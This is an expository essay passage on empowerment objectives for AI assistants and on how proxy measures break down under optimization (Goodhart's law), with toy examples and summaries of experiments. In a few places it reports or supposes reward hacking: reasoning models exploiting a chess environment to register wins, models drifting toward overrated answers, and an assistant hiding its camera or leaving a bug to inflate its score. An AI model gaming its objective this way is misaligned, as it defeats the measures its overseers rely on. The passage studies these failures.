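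Both features seem most likely to occur together in software. A developer can add another color scheme or adjustable setting to an app with little effort, and each one increases the number of states a user can reach. Repairing the function that people opened the app for may take weeks and adds only one working option. An assistant that used limited resources to raise measured empowerment as much as possible would add the settings first. No experiment has tested this exact case, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the hall.

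The mathematics also deserves some caution, since the work is a preprint and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the derivations, wrote the code and drafted the text under one researcher's direction. They also used fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for errors. The caution matters less for the hall and the swapped wires, because anyone can recount the 512 and 13 courses of events by hand. The theorem combines older results in a short proof. The simulation figures depend on the code, which the team has published.

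Evidence from people is more favorable than evidence from the constructed worlds. Reddy and colleagues analyzed 540,000 time steps of people using keyboards and eye trackers to type, control a simulated robot arm and play a video game. They computed their information score for each interface and compared it with how well people had done. The score predicted success in four of the five tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In every task, people did best on the interface with the highest score.

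In one set of records, from the game Lunar Lander, a copilot kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands. This lowered the information shared between each command and the next moment of the game, so the better interface initially scored worse. Reddy and colleagues found the expected positive relationship when they measured the commands' influence on the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later. They say the main limit on how generally their method applies is the need to know the right time span, which they found in this case by comparing the scores with the players' real results.

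The interfaces in those records also came from earlier projects that aimed to help people land, type and reach for things. The designers did not use the information score, and nobody had searched for an interface that would score well without being useful.

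## What happens to the gap as optimization grows stronger?

An assistant that maximizes measured empowerment would search for interfaces that score well, and it would accept a useless one as readily as a useful one. The damage depends on how hard it searches, so optimization pressure needs a definition that someone could check. Researchers use several:

- Training steps: how many times a learning system has adjusted itself to score higher.
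- Distance from a starting policy. Developers of language models often penalize a model for drifting from the version they started with, and they measure the drift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- Number of candidates. The best of a million designs is the result of a harder search than the best of ten.
- Size of the policy space, meaning everything the system is able to do.

Longer training tends to come with more ways to raise the score, but it doesn't have to. The robot that blocks a laser beam could train for a year without gaining any new ones.

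According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the machine-learning literature on proxies shares the finding that the gap between proxy and target widens with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. A widening gap is not always harmful, because real control can keep rising while the score rises faster.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. All four could affect an empowerment objective, but their effects change in different ways as optimization grows stronger.

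Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an assistant estimates from imperfect data how much control each available apartment would give Ann, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. That apartment is probably good, but its estimate is probably too high, because overestimated apartments are more likely to come first. If real control and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, and the error has a quarter of the variance of real control, then on average four-fifths of the top apartment's estimated lead over a typical one is real. Searching more apartments widens the gap between estimated and real control, but on average Ann still ends up somewhere better.

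Extremal Goodhart happens when a search goes far beyond the cases that made the measure look good. Among ordinary panels, those with more distinguishable colors probably serve Ann better. A panel with a million shades is unlike any of them, and most of its bits are differences she can't see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, high scores correlate with good answers. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the data behind the scoring system, and the score stops tracking the quality of those answers.

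Causal Goodhart comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Households with a lot of adjustable equipment may well be the ones whose members get most of what they want, because money buys both. An assistant that fills a poorer household with adjustable equipment raises the measure but doesn't give its members more money, which was the main reason the richer households got what they wanted.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when someone else has a stake in the score. If an app store ranked its apps by how many states they let a user reach, developers would add settings to climb the ranking. The store itself might optimize only weakly, because the pressure would come from the developers.

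The hall with the seven switches, where Ann could not get into any room, is closest to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It involves no noise and no outside party. Empowerment ranks the assistant's options sensibly in a building with hardly anything to adjust, but it fails once there are enough things to adjust.

### Where the path turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often more optimization pressure ends in harm. They generated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They trained policies on each proxy at pressures from 0, where the policy acts at random, to 1, where it is optimal for the proxy.

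In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization pressure grew. In most of the others, it never fell. The rate depends on how the rewards were sampled and doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, but the results show that the pattern can occur without special construction.

The explanation is geometric. A list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, is enough to calculate the policy's reward under any reward function. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the shape.

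A week of an assistant's time has the same geometry. Suppose the assistant has ten hours for Ann and divides them between repairing things she uses and adding settings she doesn't. Only the repairs matter to her. An hour of repairs earns one point on the proxy, and an hour of settings earns two. Starting from an idle week, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of settings for each hour of repairs. Ann benefits from the added repairs until all ten hours are filled, 3⅓ of them with repairs. After that, the assistant can gain points only by moving hours from repairs to settings, which it does until it spends no time on repairs.

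If the proxy had awarded two points for repairs and one for settings, the assistant would have run out of hours with 6⅔ of them spent on repairs, and would then have moved the rest into repairs too. The angle between the proxy and what Ann cares about is 63 degrees for the bad proxy and 27 for the good one. In this example, the outcome changes at 45 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward must rise at first whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, so light optimization gives little warning of a later fall. The true reward can start to fall when the path reaches a boundary, where some resource runs out and the path has to change direction. A path can meet many boundaries, and later turns are more likely to lower the true reward because the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks along the way.

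They use this to derive a stopping rule. If someone knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where the second factor is the length of the proxy's direction. At that point the next step would harm at least one of the true rewards that are still possible. In their experiments the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

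In Ann's ten-hour example, the good proxy's direction has length 2.24, so setting $\theta$ to 27 degrees gives a threshold of 1. The assistant gains 2.24 points per unit of distance until the hours run out and only 0.71 afterward, so the rule stops it at 6⅔ hours of repairs. Continuing would have given Ann all ten. She loses the rest because someone else whose preferences are within 27 degrees of the same proxy might care slightly more about settings than repairs, and the next step would make that person worse off.

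The stopping rule is hard to use with an objective that names no goal. It requires an upper limit on $\theta$, and if the limit is too low, the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule. An empowerment objective is supposed to serve people whatever they want, so the limit has to cover the person whose goals are furthest from the measure. The more people's goals vary, the earlier training has to stop.

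The theory also assumes that the reward for each action in each state is fixed. An assistant meets this assumption if it calculates a person's empowerment in every state beforehand and uses those numbers as rewards. In the hall, Ann's empowerment depends on whether the assistant will power the doors or the switches, so the score is not a single direction and the proof does not cover it. The intuition about boundaries still applies, because the failure in the hall comes from not having enough power for both the doors and the switches.

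Karwowski and colleagues also found that the falls were less severe in agents that gave less weight to later rewards. Their rewards were random and unrelated to power, so the finding does not refute Cannell's formula, in which a measure of power gets closer to what people value as later rewards are given more weight. But it does not support the general idea that longer planning makes proxies safer.

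### What the measure leaves out

The proxy for Ann's week gave points for repairs, but other proxies leave something out entirely. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines such proxies using a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, and increasing any feature uses up more of a limited budget. The true value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some.

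Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

The labels on Ann's panel are a feature of this kind, since the panel's empowerment is the same without them. If a label uses up anything that could go toward another color, an assistant that has fully maximized empowerment will have used none of it on labels. If labels use up nothing of that sort, the theorem doesn't apply, and the assistant has no reason to add or remove them.

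We need a further argument to tell whether this is bad for Ann. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large, provided that the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth objects that the features might not be able to fall that far. He also points out that the condition excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Real control has such a limit, because the probability of reaching a goal can't go below zero, so the condition never holds for it.

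Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, is easier to meet. It requires that at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that any state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition seems to hold for labels if Ann already has the labeled four-color panel.

Whether maximizing a proxy leaves someone better off can depend on where they started. Neth's example has two goods in amounts $x$ and $y$, a budget constraint of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, a true value of $x + y$, and a proxy of $x$ alone. Maximizing the proxy always ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a true value of 6, and a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a true value of 4. Similarly, an unlabeled panel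 is an improvement for a person who had no panel. An empowerment-maximizing assistant could therefore help people who start with very little and harm people whose arrangements already work.

The theorem covers only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how much pressure it takes to get there or how well people do on the way. Neth is clear that optimizing a proxy can improve things for a while.

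### Rare, very large errors

Another group of results treats the error in the measure as random, so that $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the error. Optimizing means choosing only from the options with the highest $M$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors have a light tail if very large ones almost never occur, as with a bell curve, and a heavy tail if very large ones are uncommon but still occur, as with the sizes of cities or fortunes.

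Suppose half of all panels give Ann the color she wants 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. An assistant scores each panel by this chance plus a random error and keeps only the panels that score above a bar. In one version, the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2. In the other, it follows a power law, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $(0.1/x)^3$. The share of kept panels that give Ann her color 90% of the time is as follows.

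| Bar | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 98% | 56% |
| 100 | 98% | 51% |

With power-law errors, a panel that scores above 100 does so because of an enormous error. Errors that large are almost as likely on a bad panel as on a good one, so the assistant does little better than if it had picked at random. With exponential errors, the good panels keep their advantage because the extra 0.8 of error that a bad panel needs is equally unlikely at any score.

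El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the general version for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, which suits real control because that is also a probability. With exponential errors, the goal improves and then levels off while the measure keeps climbing, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. The strong version occurs with power-law errors. The goal improves, peaks and then falls back to the level it would have had without selection, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

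These theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and the outcome can be far worse when it isn't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero at every level of the goal but have the heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal down without limit.

They also simulated a simple recommendation system, in which what users see gradually changes what they like. The measure treated users' tastes as more resistant to this drift than they were. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. Ann's assistant could make a similar mistake if it misjudged how quickly she gets used to what it gives her.

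*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and considers two cases. In the first, which the paper calls benign, both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The goal then keeps rising with the measure however the goal and the error are related, although the measure becomes nearly useless for ranking the top candidates. In the second, large errors occur mostly where the goal is small, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal fell faster when the tail was lighter, so a light tail gives little protection when whatever inflates the score also hurts the goal.

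In the hall, power that goes to the switches doesn't go to the doors, so the measure overstates Ann's control most when she can't reach any room. The hall isn't a random sample, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but shared resources are a common reason for errors and goals to be linked this way.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that keeping a system close to its starting policy works as a remedy only when the errors have light tails. In that case, relaxing the penalty on distance from the starting policy lets the best policy become as useful as you like. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the starting policy.

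Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in $10^{12}$ tries, and the scoring system overrates that answer by a million points. A new policy gives it once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by a thousand points, while the divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats. Now suppose the system overrates another answer by $10^{12}$ points, and the starting model gives that answer once in $10^{24}$ tries. A policy that gives it once in a million tries raises the average by a million points at a divergence of about 0.00004 nats, so the gain is larger and the divergence smaller. When errors have light tails, the starting model's chance of giving an answer falls so fast as the overrating grows that the penalty for divergence keeps pace with the gain.

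Kwa and colleagues measured the scoring models that developers use to train language models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They expect that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

For empowerment, the answer depends on whether the useless bits come from a single choice with many options or from many independent details. Because empowerment is a logarithm, each doubling of the number of options in a single choice adds only one bit. If the number of useless options varied across designs according to a power law, the bits from choosing among them would still have a light tail. But the bits from details that Ann can set independently add up, as they did for the ten objects in her living room. If the number of such details followed a power law, the error would too.

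### Adding useless switches

The hall makes it possible to watch the gap change as the search widens. With four rooms and three steps, powering the doors is worth 3.70 bits, and powering a board of $m$ switches is worth $3\log_2(m+1)$ bits. Let the assistant's search include larger and larger boards:

| Switches on the board | Score with the board on | Assistant powers | Ann reaches her room |
|---|---|---|---|
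| 1 | 3.00 | doors | always |
| 2 | 4.75 | board | never |
| 4 | 6.97 | board | never |
| 7 | 9.00 | board | never |
| 63 | 18.00 | board | never |

With one switch, Ann always reaches her room. With two, the assistant's score rises by about one bit and Ann's chance of reaching her room falls from 1 to 0. Adding more switches keeps raising the score, while Ann's chance stays at 0. A developer who tested the assistant only on the smallest board would see no sign of the problem, and no gradual decline would warn of it.

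The point of collapse depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Over a single step, the board needs five switches to beat the four doors. Over five steps, one switch is enough, because flipping it or leaving it alone at each step gives $2^5 = 32$ possible sequences of events, compared with 21 for the doors.

The gap also depends on what else the assistant can do. The table assumes that the assistant must power one circuit for all three steps. If it could change circuits between steps, then with two switches it could power the board for two steps and the doors for the last. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 5 = 45$ sequences, against 27 for the board alone, and Ann gets into her room at the end. The larger policy space helps her here, and would still help with three switches. With five or more, the assistant never powers the doors, because the board offers more options at every step.

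The board must eventually score higher because capacity keeps growing with the number of steps and the number of details that a person can control, while pursuing one of $N$ equally likely goals uses at most $\log_2 N$ bits. That limit is 2 bits for Ann's rooms and only about 20 for a million goals.

Once an assistant has given Ann everything her goals can use, it can raise the score further only by adding influence she has no use for. She loses nothing as long as there is power, money or time to spare, but a strong enough search will use all of it up.

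The argument depends on Ann keeping one goal over the whole period. If she chose a new room every three steps, she could use another 2 bits each time, so the useful information would also grow with the length of the period. A longer period would then not favor the board by itself. Adding switches would still favor it, because more switches do not increase the number of things Ann might want.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

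The breaking point in the hall is easy to calculate because the example specifies Ann's goals and the number of switches. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. Whether more optimization helps, does nothing or does harm depends on the tail of the difference between the measure and the goal. To know that difference, a developer would need the goal in mathematical form, which would make the measure unnecessary.

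They also claim that harm is the plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the measure does not constrain. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting how capable the model can become.

The argument that theory can't predict the breaking point seems right to me. The claim about the default has less support. The true reward fell in only about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and the scoring models Kwa and colleagues examined did not show heavy tails. Neither finding is very reassuring about much stronger systems, but they leave the question open.

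People can also often find the breaking point by going past it, as Ann would on the first day no door opened, but this doesn't help when failures are slow or irreversible.

Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to win against a chess engine. When the models concluded that the opponent was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. A program that can only choose among legal moves cannot do this, however long it trains. The models had a larger policy space and were capable enough to find an easier way to win within it. The experiment did not involve empowerment, but an assistant with access to the software that records what Ann can do would be in a similar position.

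*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about the true reward. The paper also has a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. For any number of bits, however small, some proxy with that many bits improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

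This applies to objectives that name no goal, because they leave out information about the goal. An empowerment objective does contain some information about what people value, such as that they would like to stay alive and able to act. That information may well rule out some of the worst catastrophes, but it did not rule out the hall, where Ann is alive and has more influence than before, but over a board of switches.

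### When the gap stays small

Stronger optimization would do little damage where nothing is scarce. It would also do little damage in the hall if Ann had only one step and there were fewer switches than rooms, because the doors would score higher. If the assistant can do only a few things, and someone has checked that the best-scoring ones are helpful, more training on the same measure will not uncover a bad one.

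The gap also tends to be smaller when the measure covers the same outcomes that people care about, as in the random worlds of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. There, empowerment and goal revelation put about 90% of pairs of states in the same order when each action led mostly to one or two outcomes, compared with about 88% in the standard setting. Making the outcomes more evenly random barely changed the figure.

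A robot that fetches things in one house might meet most of these conditions. It can do a limited number of things, its owner sees the results the same day, and it mostly moves things that somebody wanted moved. A system that designs software meets very few of them, since it can invent new settings almost without limit.

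## What have assistants trained on empowerment shown?

Researchers have trained assistants to maximize an estimate of people's empowerment, because the exact value takes too much computation. The exact value depends on the probability of every outcome of every sequence of actions, and a spacecraft with six possible thruster commands has more than $10^{77}$ command sequences for the next 100 steps.

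Measured empowerment can therefore differ from real control because the estimate differs from exact empowerment, because exact empowerment differs from real control, as it does in the hall with the switches, or both. We can learn about real control from an experiment only if it measures something that isn't used in the estimate, such as whether people reached a goal the assistant had no information about.

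### Spread as a stand-in for control

The copilot that Du and colleagues trained for Lunar Lander uses the simplest estimate of empowerment. At each moment it simulates ten futures in which the thrusters fire at random, and computes the variance of the craft's final positions. If random commands lead to very different places, the pilot probably has a lot of control. Du and colleagues compared this variance with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright.

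Variance has two sources, however. If $A$ is the sequence of actions and $S$ is the final position, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid A)\big]$$

The first term is the spread that the actions cause, and the second is the noise that remains when the actions are fixed. Suppose Ann can move a cart one meter left or right. In still air, the variance is 1 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If gusts add random movement with a standard deviation of two meters, the variance rises to 5 and her empowerment falls to 0.16 bits. If the engine then dies, the variance only falls to 4, but her empowerment is 0. An assistant that maximized variance would therefore prefer a broken cart in the wind to a working one in still air.

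Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere. Equal noise adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change which state scores best. An assistant can exploit the gusts because they always raise the score in the same place. Each score is also unreliable because it comes from ten simulated futures, and a variance computed from ten draws from a bell curve is typically off by almost half. That error is much less dangerous because it is different each time and tends to average out over training.

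Variance also depends on distance. Eleven reachable spots spaced evenly along ten meters give more empowerment than two spots ten meters apart (3.46 bits versus 1), but they have a lower variance (10 versus 25).

The first test was a small grid in which a simulated person walks straight toward a goal and an assistant can move heavy blocks out of the way. The assistant has no information about the goal. Because the grid was so small, Du and colleagues could also use a better estimate of empowerment, the logarithm of the number of different end states in 1,000 sampled sequences of moves.

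In the harder version, four blocks surround the person in the middle of the grid. Over 100 trials, the person always reached the goal with either the assistant that counted end states or the one that used variance. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates also succeeded every time, and faster, when the list contained the real goal. Its success rate fell to 55% when the real goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In these two cases, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and nothing changed until time ran out.

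The empowerment assistants were reliable but slower than an assistant that inferred the goal from a correct list. The person took 4.8 steps on average with the assistant that counted end states, 6.7 with the one that used variance, and 2.6 with the one that inferred the goal. In another version, with the person trapped in a corner, the variance assistant failed once in 100 trials, which Du and colleagues attribute to the inaccurate measure sometimes leading it to block the goal. The cruder variance estimate harmed the person only slightly here, but the score would not have reflected that harm.

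For Lunar Lander, the copilot also earned a reward for landing at the right site, though it could not observe where the site was. Du and colleagues tried weights on the empowerment term from 0.00001 to 10, and copilots did best at 0.001. With simulated pilots who chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the share of successful landings rose from 8.5% to 30.7% when they added the term. With pilots who tended to repeat their last action, the share fell from 38.4% to 37.3%.

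Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment term and 17% without it. They said that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control of the craft higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that this copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control of the sideways thrusters.

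Landing is a good independent measure because it is what the players were trying to do. However, the experiment tested adding a small amount of estimated empowerment to a reward that already included landing, and the researchers chose that amount by counting landings.

### Matching actions with their consequences

Simulating random futures stops working when the world is complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces simulation with a matching game played by neural networks. Take 256 moments from recorded play, each with a state from later in the same recording. One network receives the situation and both players' actions at each moment, and another receives the later states. The two learn to give a high score to each moment paired with its own later state, and low scores to the other 255 pairings. A third network plays the same game without the person's action.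 The difference between the two scores for a pair approximates

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

This ratio is how much more likely the later state $s^+$ became once the person's action $a^H$ was known. Suppose Ann presses her four labeled buttons equally often and the lamp always turns the color she presses. The probability of a red lamp is 0.25 before we know which button she pressed and 1 once we know she pressed red. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. The average of this logarithm over everything that happens is the mutual information in effective empowerment, and the assistant learns by trial and error to increase that average.

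Myers and colleagues reused the block grid and made it harder. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, their assistant earned much more reward, and Du and colleagues' did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then moved to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant worked from images, and its partner was a network that imitated recorded players. The average rewards in three kitchens were as follows.

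| Kitchen | Matching game | Inferred reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant never received this reward, so the result is evidence that the estimate tracks something useful. The random assistant is the most informative baseline because the two other methods rarely beat it. The gain over random is 21% to 40%.

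In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the assistant waits until the cook puts an onion in an empty pot and then adds an onion to that pot, even though another pot is nearly full and filling it would bring a soup closer to completion. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant acts to increase the effect of the cook's own actions, so it follows the cook's lead. Someone who wanted soup quickly would not like this, though someone who wanted to cook together might.

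The theorem in the same paper doesn't explain these results, because it requires a discount factor close to 1 and the standard assistant used 0.9. No people took part, and the assistant could do little in the three kitchens except carry food and get in the way.

### How much information a sample can reveal

The matching game has a ceiling. One can turn the networks' success at it into an estimate of mutual information:

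$$\hat{I} = \log_2 N + \text{average of } \log_2 q$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $q$ is the probability that the networks assign to the right match. Since a probability is never more than 1, its logarithm is never more than 0, so the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 N$. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits.

In the hall with four rooms, twenty switches and sixty steps, the board was worth about 264 bits and the doors about 7.9. With 256 candidates, even perfect networks would estimate the board at 8 bits and the doors at about 7. Measuring the true difference would take a batch of $2^{264}$ candidates. The 8-bit ceiling removes most of what an assistant could gain by adding useless switches, but it also hides real improvements above 8 bits.

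Myers and colleagues reward their assistant with the difference between two learned scores, rather than with $\hat{I}$, and nothing caps that difference. But once the networks match nearly every pair correctly, the matching game gives them almost no information about how large the ratios are. Above the ceiling, the reward depends on how the networks happen to generalize.

A larger batch raises the limit only slowly, and a better method can't fully remove it. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can use $N$ samples to guarantee with high confidence that mutual information exceeds some multiple of $\log N$.

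For example, suppose an observer records 1,000 attempts to set a board with 1,000 switches, and each attempt is a random setting that the board then shows exactly. If every setting is possible, the mutual information is 1,000 bits. If the machine behind the board allows only $2^{24}$ settings, about 17 million, it is 24 bits. Even then, there is about a 97% chance that no setting repeats in the 1,000 attempts. The two records would look alike unless the observer already knew something about the machine. A designer can get a higher estimate by assuming that the switches work independently, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

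These limits make large values hard to confirm, and a cautious estimate errs on the low side. An optimizer, however, benefits from overestimates, especially those it can cause. Networks that keep learning from the assistant's own experience correct some of these errors. If the assistant moves toward a state because the networks overrate it, the new recordings show what actually happens there.

Learning doesn't help when the estimate is accurate for the wrong quantity. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could raise its reward by doing so. Suppose a sign next to Ann's panel shows a random color and she always presses that color. If the assistant can see the sign, it can predict every press, so her presses carry 0 bits beyond what the current state shows. If the assistant turns its camera away from the sign, each press becomes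 unpredictable, and the lamp then reveals 2 bits about it. Ann's situation hasn't changed, even though the estimate is correct for what the camera records.

### Finishing the predictable part

An assistant that suggests the next piece of code to a programmer might begin a long suggestion well but then make a decision that the programmer doesn't want and has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before such decisions.

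Ellis and colleagues base their estimate on an upper bound. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries into the future can't exceed the entropy of that text, which measures how hard the text is to predict. They estimate the entropy from a single sample, the text the programmer actually wrote, by computing $-\log_2$ of the probability that a language model gives it. Text with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit. They call this estimate a rough approximation.

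They use the number to choose training examples. Starting at a random point in a program, they add pieces of the text that follows while the total stays below a threshold $\eta$, then train the assistant to write that text and stop. If the model gives the next four pieces probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With $\eta = 0.32$, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces, which are predictable, and leave the fourth to the programmer, who gets to that choice sooner.

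The training text consisted of solutions that a language model wrote to 4,138 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues did not check whether the solutions worked. For the test, other language models played the programmer on 554 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions and then add a little code. The table compares the share of problems where the finished program passed every test with the share for the best alternative in each case. The alternatives were the same assistant without training, with or without a length limit, and versions trained to write a fixed or random amount of text.

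| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained on predictable text | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The method came first in all six cases. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained on human-style text, but in the detailed results only one combination improved that much, with a pass rate of 28.2% against 9.7%. The tables don't include results for a programmer working without an assistant, so they don't show how much the best assistant helped.

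Whether the code passes the tests doesn't depend on the empowerment estimate. How often programmers accept suggestions is a weaker measure, as Ellis and colleagues point out, because a programmer may accept a plausible but buggy suggestion. When Llama 3.3 played the programmer, it accepted 54% of the short suggestions from an untrained Llama 3.1 and 32% of those from the trained version, but solved far more problems with the trained version.

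Eighteen people then worked alone on one of two Python problems for up to 25 minutes before trying the trained and untrained assistants on the same problem, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made fewer suggestions, 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the untrained assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The paper doesn't report whether people solved the problem more often or faster with either assistant. The preference is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but weaker evidence of what they could get done with it.

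The threshold was also much looser in this study. With $\eta = 4$, the assistant learned to write any text whose probability was above one in sixteen. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer it, so the threshold depended partly on human judgment.

This training puts almost no optimization pressure on the estimate, because nobody rewarded the assistant for raising a programmer's entropy. Such a reward could encourage bad behavior, since entropy is high whenever the next piece of text is hard to predict, whatever the reason. If the assistant left Ann's program with a bug that she could start to fix in sixteen equally likely ways, her next step would score 4 bits. An assistant that searched for high scores would therefore have a reason to leave the bug in. The estimate also gives choosing a variable's name as much credit as choosing an algorithm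 if both are equally hard to predict.

Researchers have also estimated the empowerment of language models themselves. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* defines empowerment over the underlying state of the environment, to capture an agent's true influence, but computes it from records of text. The estimate agreed with task success on most of the websites, which shows that it can be a useful measure. Nobody trained the agents to raise it, so the result leaves open whether the agreement would survive such training.

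### When a score rises at somebody else's expense

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a second person to the grid with the blocks. The assistant maximizes the estimated empowerment of one person, the user, and the other is a bystander. Both people want to reach a square they can share, so their goals don't conflict.

In one layout, the assistant pushes a box to the right to free the user, and the box blocks the hallway that the bystander needs. Stepping aside without pushing anything would have left the user just as well off. The assistant could also have pulled the box back, but it never learned to, because its score doesn't include the bystander. The bystander's estimated empowerment and reward both fell. Training on the variance estimate or on either of two counts of reachable states led to the same result.

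Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the goal and of a key that each person had to collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 versions, but that rate depends on their hand-designed layout, which has a narrow hallway. In the paper's current version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, compared with an assistant that acted at random. These percentages count only losses in the bystander's estimated empowerment, so they do not show how often the user's score rose at the same time or how often anyone's reward fell.

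The estimator for the user's own control varies the user's first action and then assumes that everyone moves at random. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on effective empowerment, because random behavior has the highest entropy, but the estimate can also be too high. When Ann presses red seven times in ten, her presses carry 1.36 bits, but this estimator would give 2.

The estimate can also be far too low. Suppose Ann stands in a long corridor and can step left or right. After ten steps she can be in any of eleven places, so her empowerment is 3.46 bits. An estimate that treats only her first step as deliberate and the other nine as random gives 0.08 bits. An assistant that relies on this estimate will mostly respond to what happens within a few steps of the person.

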